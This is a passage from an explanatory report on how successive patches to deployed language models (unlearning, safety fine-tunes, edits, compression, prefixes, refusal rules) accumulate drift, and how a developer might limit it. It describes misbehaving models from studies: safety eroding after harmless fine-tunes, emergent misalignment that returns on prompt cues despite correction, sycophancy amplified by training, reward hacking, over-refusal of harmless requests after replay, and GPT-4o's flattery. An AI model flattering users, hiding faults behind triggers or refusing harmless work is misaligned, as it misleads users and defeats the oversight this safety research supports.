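| *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* | 5 rounds of 80 examples | Retrained model |
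| *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* | 4 sets of news articles | Model after the first request |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 deletion | Original model |

These studies show that sequential unlearning can destroy a model's abilities and move it far from where it started, and that some methods slow this down. None of them repeated the pretraining of a language model, so they don't show how far a deployed model would be from a clean retrain after several hundred deletions.

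### The order of requests

Request order can still matter, but how much depends on the method. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) tested methods for deleting the same 30 targets from Stable Diffusion in five different orders. SISS, an older method, succeeded on 75% of the targets on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between orders. ReTrack, another older method, averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 9 points, and the paper's own method averaged 91% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Some of this variation may be noise between runs.

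*A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) avoids the problem by training a separate small set of added weights for each request, always starting from the same original model, and then merging them. The merged model depends only on which requests it includes, so 50 requests to a model that handles images and text gave identical results in the original, reversed and random orders. As with batch-equivalent edits, the result may still be far from a retrained model.

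When each deletion starts from the model left by the previous one, a company has only limited control over the order of deletions. *ICCU* (2026), which works through the prompt instead of the weights, assumes that developers collect requests and process them in periodic rounds. A company could choose the order within a round, but not which requests arrive in later rounds, because people decide when to ask for deletion.

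## Repeated corrective fine-tuning and mixed kinds of patch

A company can't choose when users will find the next jailbreak. It responds to each one with a corrective fine-tune, and between fine-tunes it edits facts, deletes data and compresses the model to make it cheaper to run. Any of these changes can partly undo an earlier one.

### How fixing one fault reopens another

A corrective fine-tune changes weights that the model also uses for other behaviours, and its few examples contain little information about what those should be. The loss does not penalise changes to these other behaviours unless the developer adds a term for this.

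Suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, both zero, and two scores depend on them:

A = w₁

B = −0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂

A measures how reliably the model refuses jailbreaks and has a target of 1. B measures how readily it answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, and is already at its target of 0. Fine-tuning on A alone raises w₁ to 1, which lowers B to −0.6. Users complain, so the company fine-tunes on B. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that raises B fastest, (−0.6, 0.8), and stops at w₁ = 0.64 and w₂ = 0.48. B is back at 0, but A has fallen to 0.64, so more than a third of the original shortfall in A has returned.

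| Latest fine-tune | A (target 1) | B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Fix A | 1 | −0.60 |
| Fix B | 0.64 | 0 |
| Fix A again | 1 | −0.22 |
| Fix B again | 0.87 | 0 |

Each pair of fixes leaves A with 0.6² = 0.36 of its previous error, where 0.6 is the overlap between the two behaviours. In the recursion for D, a is 0.36, and the error soon disappears. If the overlap were 0.95, 36% of the error would remain after ten pairs of fixes. A single fine-tune on both behaviours would settle at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.75, where both scores are right.

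This is a favourable case, because the company tests both behaviours after every fix and some setting of the weights satisfies both targets. If it stopped testing for the jailbreak once the first fix had passed, it wouldn't notice if the fault came back. If the targets conflict, joint training can only find a compromise. Reward models score responses during reinforcement learning, and *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared ones trained for helpfulness, for harmlessness or for both. The models trained for both did not consistently come close to the specialised ones.

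### Three harmless fine-tunes in a row

Even training unrelated to safety can weaken it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's existing matrices and learns a change to each as the product of two thin matrices. They merged the change into the weights after each task, so the next task started from the updated model.

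They tried all six orders and tested the models on 240 harmful requests. On average, Mistral went from answering 52.1% of the requests to 68.7%, and Llama from 5.8% to 33.5%. Every order ended above the starting level. Three rounds of training on code alone also raised the share answered, by 17.5 percentage points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama, so the increase doesn't require a mixture of tasks.

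The effect of each task depended on what had come before. The science questions raised Llama's share to only 10.4% when they came first, but the share ended at 47.7% on average when they came last. The damage didn't always grow with each round. In one order, Mistral's share fell from 72.9% to 57.9% in the final round.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this kind of loss as forgetting, in which new training disturbs weights that the safe behaviour depends on. A standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 examples to every round: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. They trained the model to give these responses, to match the original model's raw output scores for them, or both. The table shows the results in percent after three rounds, averaged over three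 of the orders. The harmless requests in this test resemble dangerous ones.

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Giving the replayed responses | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
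| Matching the original's outputs | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Matching the original model's outputs pulls the model towards a fixed reference, which keeps *a* below 1 in the recursion. But the result is only as good as the reference, and the original Mistral answered half of the harmful requests. Training on the refusals themselves made Mistral refuse far more than the original did, including two thirds of the harmless requests. A replay set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests reduced refusals of harmless requests by 11 to 15 percentage points in the two orders tested, but increased the share of harmful requests answered by 1 to 6 points.

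Scores on the three tasks did not reflect any of this. Mistral's average code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, so a company that tested each fine-tune only on its own task would have seen no difference between a model that answered 1% of harmful requests and one that answered 70%.

All the training conditions were sequential, so the experiment doesn't show whether one joint run on the three tasks would have done less damage. The models also replayed refusals right up to the final test, which leaves open how long the benefit lasts once replay stops. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), however, reports that adding safety examples did not reliably preserve safety through continued fine-tuning. Its explanation is that the usual safe responses are unlike anything the model would otherwise write, so the model learns them as an isolated habit that later training easily overwrites.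 In the paper, models kept more of their safety through later fine-tunes when they were trained on safe responses that were closer to their own language and addressed the content of the request.

### Several safety fixes in succession

Arif and colleagues proposed patching models with trained prefixes and made separate ones against toxic language, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests. On Llama-2-7B, the toxicity prefix cut the share of test prompts that produced a toxic response within 25 attempts from 99.2% to 12.5%. They suggest that developers could combine several prefixes, but this result is for a single prefix, so it doesn't show whether adding a second would weaken the first.

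A developer who makes safety fixes by fine-tuning can avoid stacking them by starting from the original weights each time. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran two rounds in which an automated attacker looked for jailbreaks and the model was then trained to refuse them. They started both rounds of training from the original model, citing forgetting as the reason, and used training data that included successful attacks collected so far and 20,000 ordinary conversations. By the end, the attacker's success rate had fallen to 7%. The procedure resembles a batch edit because each release contains only one fine-tune. Each round takes more compute as the number of stored attacks grows, but even a fine-tune on all of them takes far less than pretraining.

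Developers can also check for side effects while choosing a fix. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, warn that reducing one fault can worsen another. They had an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to fix ten faults jointly in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They rejected any fix that significantly worsened one of the ten or made the model refuse more harmless requests. The agent tested more than 50 candidate fixes in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

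This is good evidence that a small joint fix can achieve a lot, but it doesn't show how much worse ten successive fixes would have been. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a later update might involve.

Consistency training is one example of a fix with side effects. It trains a model to behave the same way when the prompt varies, and it needs no labelled answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied it to models deliberately trained to have faults. The training suppressed reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but amplified sycophancy. A model that flatters users however they word a question is already consistent, so the training reinforces the flattery. The paper recommends fixing sycophancy before consistency training and searching for faults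 again afterwards.

A patched model can also pass its tests while the fault remains. If someone fine-tunes a model to write insecure code, it may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced this fault in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then tried to correct it with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. The corrected models could pass the standard test questions, but even after 10,000 examples, harmful answers returned when the prompt contained cues from the faulty training, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

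Joint training had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code and good conversations in a single fine-tune. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the Python format. A clean retrain would leave out the insecure code, which neither a later correction nor a joint run does. A developer who knows which data caused a fault therefore has a good reason to go back to a version from before the model was trained on it.

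Jailbreak fixes may be narrow in a similar way. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and Le, 2025) argues that developers patch the specific mechanism of each attack, so many similar attacks still work. If this is right, developers will need more fixes than there are kinds of fault, and each extra fine-tune may disturb the earlier ones.

### Adding a safety correction to fine-tuned weights

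Customers often adapt a model after its developer has finished testing it. *Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents* (ICML 2026) argues that even harmless adaptation can make a coding agent's unsafe behaviour recoverable while its usefulness stays the same or improves. It attributes the problem to safety training that suppresses unsafe behaviour only narrowly and superficially, and calls for training that changes the agent's internal workings so that safe behaviour survives later updates. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's measurements support the general point, but come from single requests. A coding agent also plans edits, calls tools and runs tests, and a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might still take an unsafe step during a long task.

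Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, try to restore safety after such a fine-tune without repeating the safety training. They compute one correction, φ, for each original model and add it to whatever weights a customer's fine-tune produces:

deployed weights = fine-tuned weights + φ

They find φ by simulating the damage. They train a copy of the original model for one step on a batch of harmful examples and a batch of ordinary ones, which makes it slightly less safe. They then freeze this copy, add φ to its weights, and adjust φ so that the combined model refuses harmful requests and still does ordinary tasks. Next they remove φ, damage the copy a little more, and adjust φ again. They repeat this many times, so φ is trained to work at every stage of the damage, from slight to severe. φ is small because it has the same thin-matrix form as a LoRA change. The developer can find it without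 seeing the customer's data.

Li and colleagues tested φ on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. After fine-tuning on purely harmful data, the models responded safely to 2% to 18% of harmful requests. Adding φ raised this to 100% in all six cases. When the customer's data mixed harmful examples with a real task, φ raised the rate to at least 94%, and task accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points.

Older methods also add a correction, but they scale it up or down, and no single strength suits every customer. Raising the strength of one such method, RESTA, increased safety on a maliciously fine-tuned model from 10.5% to 74.4%, but reduced accuracy on another customer's harmless summarising task from 50.4% to 6.3%. With φ, safety was 99.7% and accuracy was 50.4%.

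φ restores refusal. A model could score 100% on plainly harmful requests by refusing everything that sounds dangerous, including harmless requests, and the other tests (summaries, database queries and school mathematics) would not reveal it. Replay did the most harm on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and Li and colleagues leave fine-grained safety boundaries to future work. They also applied φ after only one fine-tune, although the safety rate was still at least 98.7% when that fine-tune ran for 30 passes through the customer's data. Because φ is a separate addition, a developer could subtract it before the next fine-tune and add it back afterwards, so the corrections need not accumulate.

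*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) uses a formula, with no training, to write the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights. The refusal direction is a direction in the model's internal activations associated with refusing. The paper reports substantially better safety across several fine-tuned models.

However, keeping this direction intact doesn't guarantee safety. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, matching the original's outputs left Mistral's refusal direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.98 (1 means the same direction), but the model still answered 46.7% of harmful requests. Training on refusals reduced the similarity to 0.72, and the model answered only 1%. A developer who tracked only this direction would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order.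 In Llama, removing the direction after training on refusals eliminated just 6% of the refusals, so the model had evidently learned to refuse in some other way.

### Edits, unlearning and compression on one model

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested 417 combinations of edits, unlearning and compression, mainly on Llama 3 8B. It applied each pair of changes in both orders and measured how well each change worked after both had been applied. For each pair, the paper reports the error in the better order and the difference between the two orders, from which we can work out the success rate in each order. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded when the same model also went through unlearning, listing the better order first.

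| Unlearning method | Edits by fine-tuning | Edits by MEMIT | Edits by LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 / 0 | 48 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retaining term | 99 / 32 | 93 / 53 | 100 / 44 |
| RMU | 100 / 99 | 97 / 96 | 100 / 100 |

RMU disturbs the model's internal representations of texts on the subject to be forgotten. With RMU, the order of editing and unlearning made almost no difference. With gradient ascent, no edits survived in the worse order, presumably the one where unlearning came second. All LoRA edits survived in the better order, but that doesn't make the combination a good choice, because models given it scored at most 36% on a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%.

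The order of patches can also affect how much knowledge is deleted. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined LoRA edits with unlearning by gradient ascent with a retaining term, the model answered 30% of questions on hazardous knowledge correctly in one order and 54% in the other. A company that used the worse order could believe it had removed knowledge that the model mostly still had.

The order of editing and compression also affects how well edits survive. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested quantisation and pruning (setting some weights to zero). Edits survived better if they came before quantisation with GPTQ but after quantisation with AWQ. With GPTQ at four bits per weight, edits by fine-tuning succeeded 79% of the time in the better order and 43% in the worse one.

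Edits generally worked better when made after pruning, while unlearning mostly worked better before it. No single order is therefore best for a company that does all three. A company that keeps a full-precision copy, patches it and compresses it for each release always compresses last, so it should repeat its tests of old edits and unlearning on the compressed version that users will get.

A general test would miss much of this, as it did in the long editing runs. With MEMIT and a pruning method called Wanda, edit success was 95% in one order and 71% in the other, but general knowledge scores were the same to the nearest percentage point.

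These experiments mostly combine two changes, and each editing test used batches of 50 edits. They measure success at each task rather than distance from a clean retrain, and they don't include corrective fine-tunes aimed at safety. The best evidence on combining such fine-tunes with other patches is the finding that 32 steps of harmless fine-tuning can bring back much of the knowledge unlearning had suppressed.

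### The GPT-4o rollback

The clearest case from a deployed system is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering. It was one in a series, as OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. When preparing an update, OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and tests that before release.

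The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also prefer a response because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes this preference probably amplified the flattery once the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal.

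OpenAI did test the combined model. Automatic tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. Testing the combined model is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because a fault can still get through if no test covers it. The user trial may have had the same bias as the reward signal, since both relied on what users liked. A filter has the same problem when all its measurements come from one faulty sensor.

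OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

Another corrective fine-tune would have required OpenAI to identify the cause, collect examples and check for new side effects while hundreds of millions of people were using the faulty model. Restoring the old version removed the fault whatever its cause, but also removed the update's improvements. This worked because OpenAI had kept a recent version that it trusted. If the fault had built up slowly over many updates, the previous version would have had most of it too.

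After the rollback, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced changes to training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when the user trial looked good.

The case is weaker evidence about accumulated drift. OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed. Its account gives no results for versions with one change left out, so the feedback signal alone might have caused most of the problem. It also doesn't compare the model with a clean retrain, which would show whether earlier updates had already moved GPT-4o in the same direction.

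Outsiders can't fill these gaps. The Oxford AIGI essay points out that companies disclose little about how often they update their deployed models. If users complain that an assistant has become worse at following instructions over six months, the cause could be several hundred small patches, one bad fine-tune, stronger compression or a new system prompt. To tell these apart, an investigator would need an ordered list of the changes, the weights saved between them, and a clean retrain for comparison.

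## Limiting drift without a full retrain

A company that keeps an ordered list of its patches and the weights saved between them can use these records to limit drift as well as investigate it. It can also give the model an estimate of how certain each weight is, which patched models usually lack.

### Carrying an uncertainty over the weights

*Efficient Weight-Space Laplace-Gaussian Filtering and Smoothing for Sequential Deep Learning* (Sliwa, Schneider et al., 2024) treats a network's weights as the hidden quantity in a filter and each new training task as a measurement. The filter stores the current weights m and a covariance C, which describes how far the weights could move without harming earlier tasks.

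The predict step leaves the weights alone and adds a noise covariance Q to the uncertainty, which is additive covariance inflation:

C⁻ = C + Q

The update step trains the network on the new task, with a penalty on movement. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

loss on the new task + (λ/2) × (θ − m)ᵀ(C⁻)⁻¹(θ − m)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Movement is expensive in directions that earlier tasks determined well and cheap in the others. Suppose a fix requires the sum of two weights to rise by 1, and their variances are 0.01 and 0.99. The cheapest solution raises the first weight by 0.01 and the second by 0.99. After training, the filter adds the curvature of the new task's loss to (C⁻)⁻¹, and the inverse of the result is the new covariance.

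A full covariance would be far too large to store, so Sliwa and colleagues store its inverse as one number per weight plus a matrix with k columns, which holds the k strongest directions in which weights matter together. After each task, they add the new directions and keep only the strongest k. With k = 10, a model with eight billion weights would still need about 88 billion numbers, eleven times as many as the model has.

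Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a well-known method from 2017, is a special case. It sets Q to zero and ignores interactions between weights. For each earlier task, it adds a penalty on every weight i of

(λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − old θᵢ)²

Fᵢ is the Fisher information for weight i, the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight, and estimates curvature. Ignoring interactions between weights makes the penalty stricter than necessary. If an earlier task depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 does no harm, but EWC penalises both changes.

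Sliwa and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits. In one test, the model learned five tasks in sequence, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. In the other, it learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. The table shows the average percent accuracy across all tasks after training on the last one.

| Method | Five shuffled versions | Two sets of digits |
|---|---|---|
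| No penalty | 66.3 | 49.2 |
| EWC | 89.2 | 80.5 |
| OSLA (keeps interactions within each layer) | 92.0 | 83.8 |
| Laplace-Gaussian filter | 93.6 | 83.0 |

Without a penalty, the network in the second test evidently forgot the first five digits. Each of the penalties prevented most of this forgetting, and the choice of penalty mattered much less than having one. All these runs set Q to zero, so they don't test the added noise.

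The effect of Q is easiest to see with one weight. Suppose λ is 1 and every patch determines the weight equally well, with a curvature of 1.

| Added noise Q | How far the 100th patch moves the weight towards its target | Share of the resulting value left after ten more patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 91% |
| 0.011 | 10% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% |

Without added noise, each patch reduces the filter's uncertainty, so later patches change the model less and less until it effectively stops changing. With too much noise, each patch largely overwrites the earlier ones. Using a single noise level, Q, for the whole network means compromising between these two problems.

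A developer who knows which weights should change can do better. In another experiment, Sliwa and colleagues trained a network to recognise cancerous cells in images that grew brighter from task to task. The penalty improved average accuracy but made the network worse at the newest task. They then added noise only to the lowest layer, which they expected brightness to affect most. This improved accuracy on the newest task and kept the average about the same. However, a company fixing a jailbreak rarely knows in advance which layer should change. Sliwa and colleagues also acknowledge that the noise can be hard to set in practice.

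They also warn that the method may be infeasible for models with millions of weights, and their digit network had fewer than half a million. The curvature calculation needs a column for every possible output, and a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000.

For a deployed language model, the first covariance would have to come from a sample of the pretraining text, and the method would treat abilities missing from that sample as safe to change. The penalty would also make deletion requests harder to carry out, because it protects whatever the weights already hold, including the content the company wants to remove.

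### Reapplying all patches to the original weights

A simpler way to limit drift is to keep the original weights and the data for every patch. At intervals, the company discards the patched weights and computes one joint patch to the original weights for all the requests so far.

Reapplying all the patches together removes inherited error because the joint patch never uses weights that earlier patches have distorted. In the recursion for D with a = 1.05 and e = 0.01, doing this after every 50 patches would make inherited error peak at 2.09 before each reset to zero, instead of reaching 26.1 after 100 patches.

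The joint patch still introduces error, because it relies on the same few examples and repeats any systematic fault in the method. Requests can also conflict or compete for the same weights, which probably explains why success fell as the batch grew in the 10,000-edit experiments.

For model edits, the company can store the running totals A and B instead of the separate requests. In Llama 3 8B, A takes about 0.8 gigabytes and B about 0.2 gigabytes for each edited matrix. Unlearning and corrective fine-tunes have no such summary, so the company has to keep their training examples.

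Some patch data depend on the model that produced them. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, tested this with an unlearning method for image classifiers. For each image to delete, the method finds a slightly altered copy that the model misclassifies, then fine-tunes the model on that copy with the wrong label. This makes the model less confident about the original image. In five rounds of 1,000 deletions each, altered copies made with the latest model worked slightly better than copies made in advance with the original model. The difference could grow over more rounds, so a company should store the requests themselves and recompute everything else when it reapplies them.

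Available compute limits how often a company can restart from the original weights and reapply all its patches jointly. Suppose the compute for a joint patch is proportional to the number of requests it covers. Restarting for each of 500 requests would then take as much compute as 125,250 single patches. Patching one request at a time, and restarting only after every 50, would take as much as about 3,250.

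Ren and colleagues, in their survey of unlearning, suggest unlearning the whole forget set each time instead of working in sequence. They cite a finding that a random 5% of a forget set can work about as well as all of it, which would greatly reduce the computation needed. That may be true when many passages cover the same subject. If each request concerns a different person, a random 5% would leave out most of those people.

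A fixed interval can also be too long. In one series of news deletions in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.473 after the first request to 0.415 after the second and 0.103 after the third. A company that planned to reapply its patches together after every 50 requests would have had a badly damaged model by the third. It should test old abilities after each patch and reapply the patches sooner if those abilities decline.

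With deletion requests, the developer may not be allowed to keep the data and original weights that joint reapplication needs. In the setting of *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization*, the developer discards each deleted item once its request is complete, so a later joint patch can't include it. The original weights are also a problem because they still contain everything people have asked the developer to delete. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* reserves the term "perfect unlearning" for the case where the developer may keep only the published model, which makes joint reapplication impossible.

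### Letting requests accumulate

A company can also patch less often by collecting deletion requests and processing them in batches. With 500 requests a year and monthly batches, it would make 12 unlearning passes of about 42 requests each. Requests would wait about 15 days on average and a month at most.

Fewer passes don't always mean less drift. If every pass adds an error of 0.01 however many requests it handles, and old errors neither fade nor grow, 12 passes add 0.12 and 500 add 5. If the error is instead proportional to the number of requests in the pass, the total is 5 either way. For certified Newton steps, the worst-case bound grows with the square of the batch size, so larger passes could use up the error budget sooner. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* notes that computing resources can restrict how much a developer can unlearn at once, which may also limit the size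 of a pass.

Delaying patches until the next round leaves known problems in the deployed model. The GDPR requires companies to erase personal data "without undue delay", but the model can keep revealing the data until that round. If a jailbreak fix waits a month, attackers can use the jailbreak for that month. A company would probably need separate queues, with factual updates waiting longest and safety faults patched immediately.

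### Patches outside the weights

An immediate patch doesn't have to change the weights. The prefix method of Arif and colleagues places 50 trained vectors, in the same form as ordinary token vectors, before the model's input. For Llama-2-7B this adds about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size.

Training moves the patched model towards a safer reference model. Arif and colleagues first train the prefix to reproduce the reference model's responses. They then take pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from each model, and train the prefix to make the safer one more likely. They discard pairs in which the two responses are about equally safe or the safer one is still unsafe. The developer needs only the reference model's text, so the reference can be another company's model.

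Training a prefix against toxic language took 1.7 hours and reduced toxicity by 69%. A LoRA fine-tune with about 200 times as many trainable parameters took 2.3 hours and reduced toxicity by 73%. The prefix made each answer 2.5% slower and LoRA made it 24% slower, although developers can avoid most of LoRA's delay by merging the change into the weights. The patched models resisted harmful requests about as well as their safer reference models. The method requires such a reference model, which may not exist for a newly discovered jailbreak.

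Arif and colleagues' own test shows strong interference between two of their prefixes, which they call composable. They trained one prefix against toxic language and another against gender bias, then tried several ways of combining them on Llama-2-7B. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Prefix | Prompts that produced a toxic response (%) | Gendered-language score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.66 |
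| Toxicity only | 43 | 0.70 |
| Bias only | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average of the two | 100 | 0.60 |
| Bias prefix trained on top of the toxicity prefix | 83 | 0.15 |
| One prefix trained on toxicity, then on bias | 58 | 0.03 |

The 0% for the bias prefix is misleading because the text quality had collapsed. Averaging the two prefixes removed nearly all the benefit of both. Training a second prefix on top of the first raised the share of prompts with toxic responses from 43% to 83%, even though half of the new training examples concerned toxicity. Continuing to train a single prefix worked better but still lost part of the first fix. Prefixes can therefore drift as weights do, even if the underlying weights stay fixed.

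A prefix has the advantage of being quick to replace. A company could keep the examples for every fault and train a new prefix on all of them for each new patch. This would be joint reapplication, and it would take a few hours. The experiment didn't include this option.

Refusal rules interfere much less. *ICCU* groups the passages in a deletion request by subject and has a language model write a short rule for each group. The developer can then discard the passages, keeping only each group's rule and the average of its embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. When a user asks a question, the system measures how far the question's embedding is from each stored average. If none is close, the model answers normally. Otherwise, the language model checks the question against the three nearest rules, and the system refuses if any of them match.

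After three requests to remove hazardous knowledge from Qwen3-14B, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 79.6% to 27.1%, close to guessing. Accuracy on general knowledge questions fell only from 74.7% to 73.1%, while gradient ascent reduced it to 23.9%. In a longer test, 20 requests, each covering five of TOFU's invented authors, together produced 400 rules. The refusal rate for any earlier request changed by at most two percentage points as later requests arrived.

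The rules interact slightly, although the paper describes the method as free of interference. In the longer test, wrongful refusals on retained questions rose from 2% to 5%. The system also sets one distance threshold for all requests, based on the most widely scattered one, so a single request can send more harmless questions to the second check. A company with thousands of requests would need to keep measuring wrongful refusals.

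The knowledge meant to be deleted remains in the weights under both methods. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out the prefix or the rules, so these patches work only where the company controls the model's inputs. A rule can also be sensitive. For example, "Refuse questions about Ana's medical history" reveals that such a history exists, and the company has to keep the rule as long as it wants the block to work.

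External patches are probably most useful as temporary measures. A rule could block Ana's data within minutes while her request waits for the next unlearning round, and a prefix could reduce harm from a jailbreak until the next joint fine-tune.

### Removing a patch

When a patch is itself faulty, the surest remedy is to restore the version saved just before it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this also discards every later patch. If patch 120 of 500 is faulty, the company has to return to version 119 and reapply the 380 patches that followed. Each saved copy of a model with eight billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes, so saving one after each of 500 patches takes about 8 terabytes.

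Subtracting only the faulty patch's change to the weights is quicker, but later patches may have built on it. In the earlier two-weight example, the first fix made the model refuse jailbreaks and the second corrected the excessive refusals that resulted. Together they set the weights to 0.64 and 0.48. The first fix had raised the first weight by 1, so subtracting it leaves −0.36 and 0.48. The jailbreak score falls to −0.36, below its value of 0 before any patch, and the score for answering harmless questions that sound dangerous rises to 0.6, above its target of 0. Without the first fix, the second has no excessive refusals to correct, so it makes the model too permissive.

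The company can exactly remove a patch if no patch depends on another. For batch-equivalent edits with keys and residuals computed from the original weights, it can subtract one edit's contribution from A and B and recompute the weights, which gives the model it would have had without that edit. Each edit's key and residual take about 74 kilobytes per edited matrix in Llama 3 8B, so storing them for 500 edits is easy. If the patches are separately trained sets of added weights that all started from the same original model, the company can remove a faulty set by merging the others again without it.

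Refusal rules are the easiest patches to remove, since the company only has to delete them. *ICCU* tested every combination of its biology, cybersecurity and chemistry rules. Adding or removing the rules for the other subjects changed each subject's refusal rate by less than one percentage point. A prefix trained on top of another is harder to separate, because it has only been used with the first one in place.

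Storing the weight change from an unlearning pass is a risk because anyone with that change and the current weights can restore the deleted content.

Rolling back to an earlier version does not have to lose everything the model has learned since. The Laplace-Gaussian filter has a backward pass, called smoothing, that updates saved earlier versions with information from later tasks without using the data again. On the cell images, smoothing raised accuracy on the first task from 61% to 70%. But it would also carry some of the effects of a faulty patch into the earlier versions, so the company would have to leave that patch out of the series first.

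### Comparing the measures

The table compares the four measures, using the distances from the original weights, the jointly patched model and the clean retrain.

| Measure | Storage | Cost per patch | Can one patch be removed? | Distance it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty over the weights | At least one extra number per weight, usually many more | A fine-tune and a curvature calculation | No, the covariance combines them all | From the jointly patched model, approximately |
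| Joint reapplication | Original weights and data for every patch | Grows with the number of requests covered | Yes, in the next joint round | From the jointly patched model, which is zero after each round |
| Patches outside the weights | About 200,000 numbers for a prefix, or a list of rules | Hours of training for a prefix, or a short computation for rules, plus some delay per answer | Yes for rules, not reliably for combined prefixes | From the original weights, which stay fixed |
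| Rollback or removal | Saved versions or separate weight changes | Low, unless later patches need redoing | Yes, if later patches don't depend on it | From the original weights, by undoing changes |

None of these measures limits how far the patched model can be from a cleanly retrained one, since even a perfect joint patch can produce a different model than a clean retrain would. To measure that gap, the company needs a retrained model for comparison, at least at a smaller scale.

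## Deciding when to retrain

If the cheaper measures aren't enough, a company has to retrain. It then has to decide how much of the model to discard and when.

### Three depths of retraining

The least drastic option is joint reapplication, which discards the patched weights and applies all the patches together to the original weights. A company can also return to the base model and repeat all of post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The most drastic option is a clean retrain, which discards every weight, including the base model's.

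| Depth | Faults it can remove | Faults that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reapplication | Errors inherited from patch to patch, and any patch the company now leaves out | Anything wrong with the original weights or the patching method |
| Repeating post-training | Also harmful fine-tuning data, a bad reward signal, and safety fixes that undo one another | Personal data and outdated facts from the pretraining text |
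| Clean retrain | Also the influence of deleted pretraining data | Faults in the remaining data or the training method |

The source of a fault therefore determines how far back retraining must go. If insecure code in the fine-tuning data makes a model misbehave, repeating post-training without that code removes the cause. GPT-4o's flattery also arose after pretraining, although restoring the previous version was faster than repeating post-training. If someone's medical history was in the pretraining text, removing its influence without an approximate method requires retraining from scratch on data that excludes it.

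Repeating post-training may leave many of the model's weak spots in place. Chang and colleagues found that changing the safety-training seed hardly affected which jailbreaks worked, while changing the pretraining seed had a larger effect. A company that repeats post-training to stop jailbreaks should therefore change the safety data as well as the seed.

### Schedules, budgets and checks

The simplest rule for when to retrain is a fixed schedule, such as every six months or every 200 patches. It needs no measurements, and the company can reserve staff and computing time in advance. But the schedule doesn't depend on the model's condition, so the company may retrain a sound model or keep using a damaged one.

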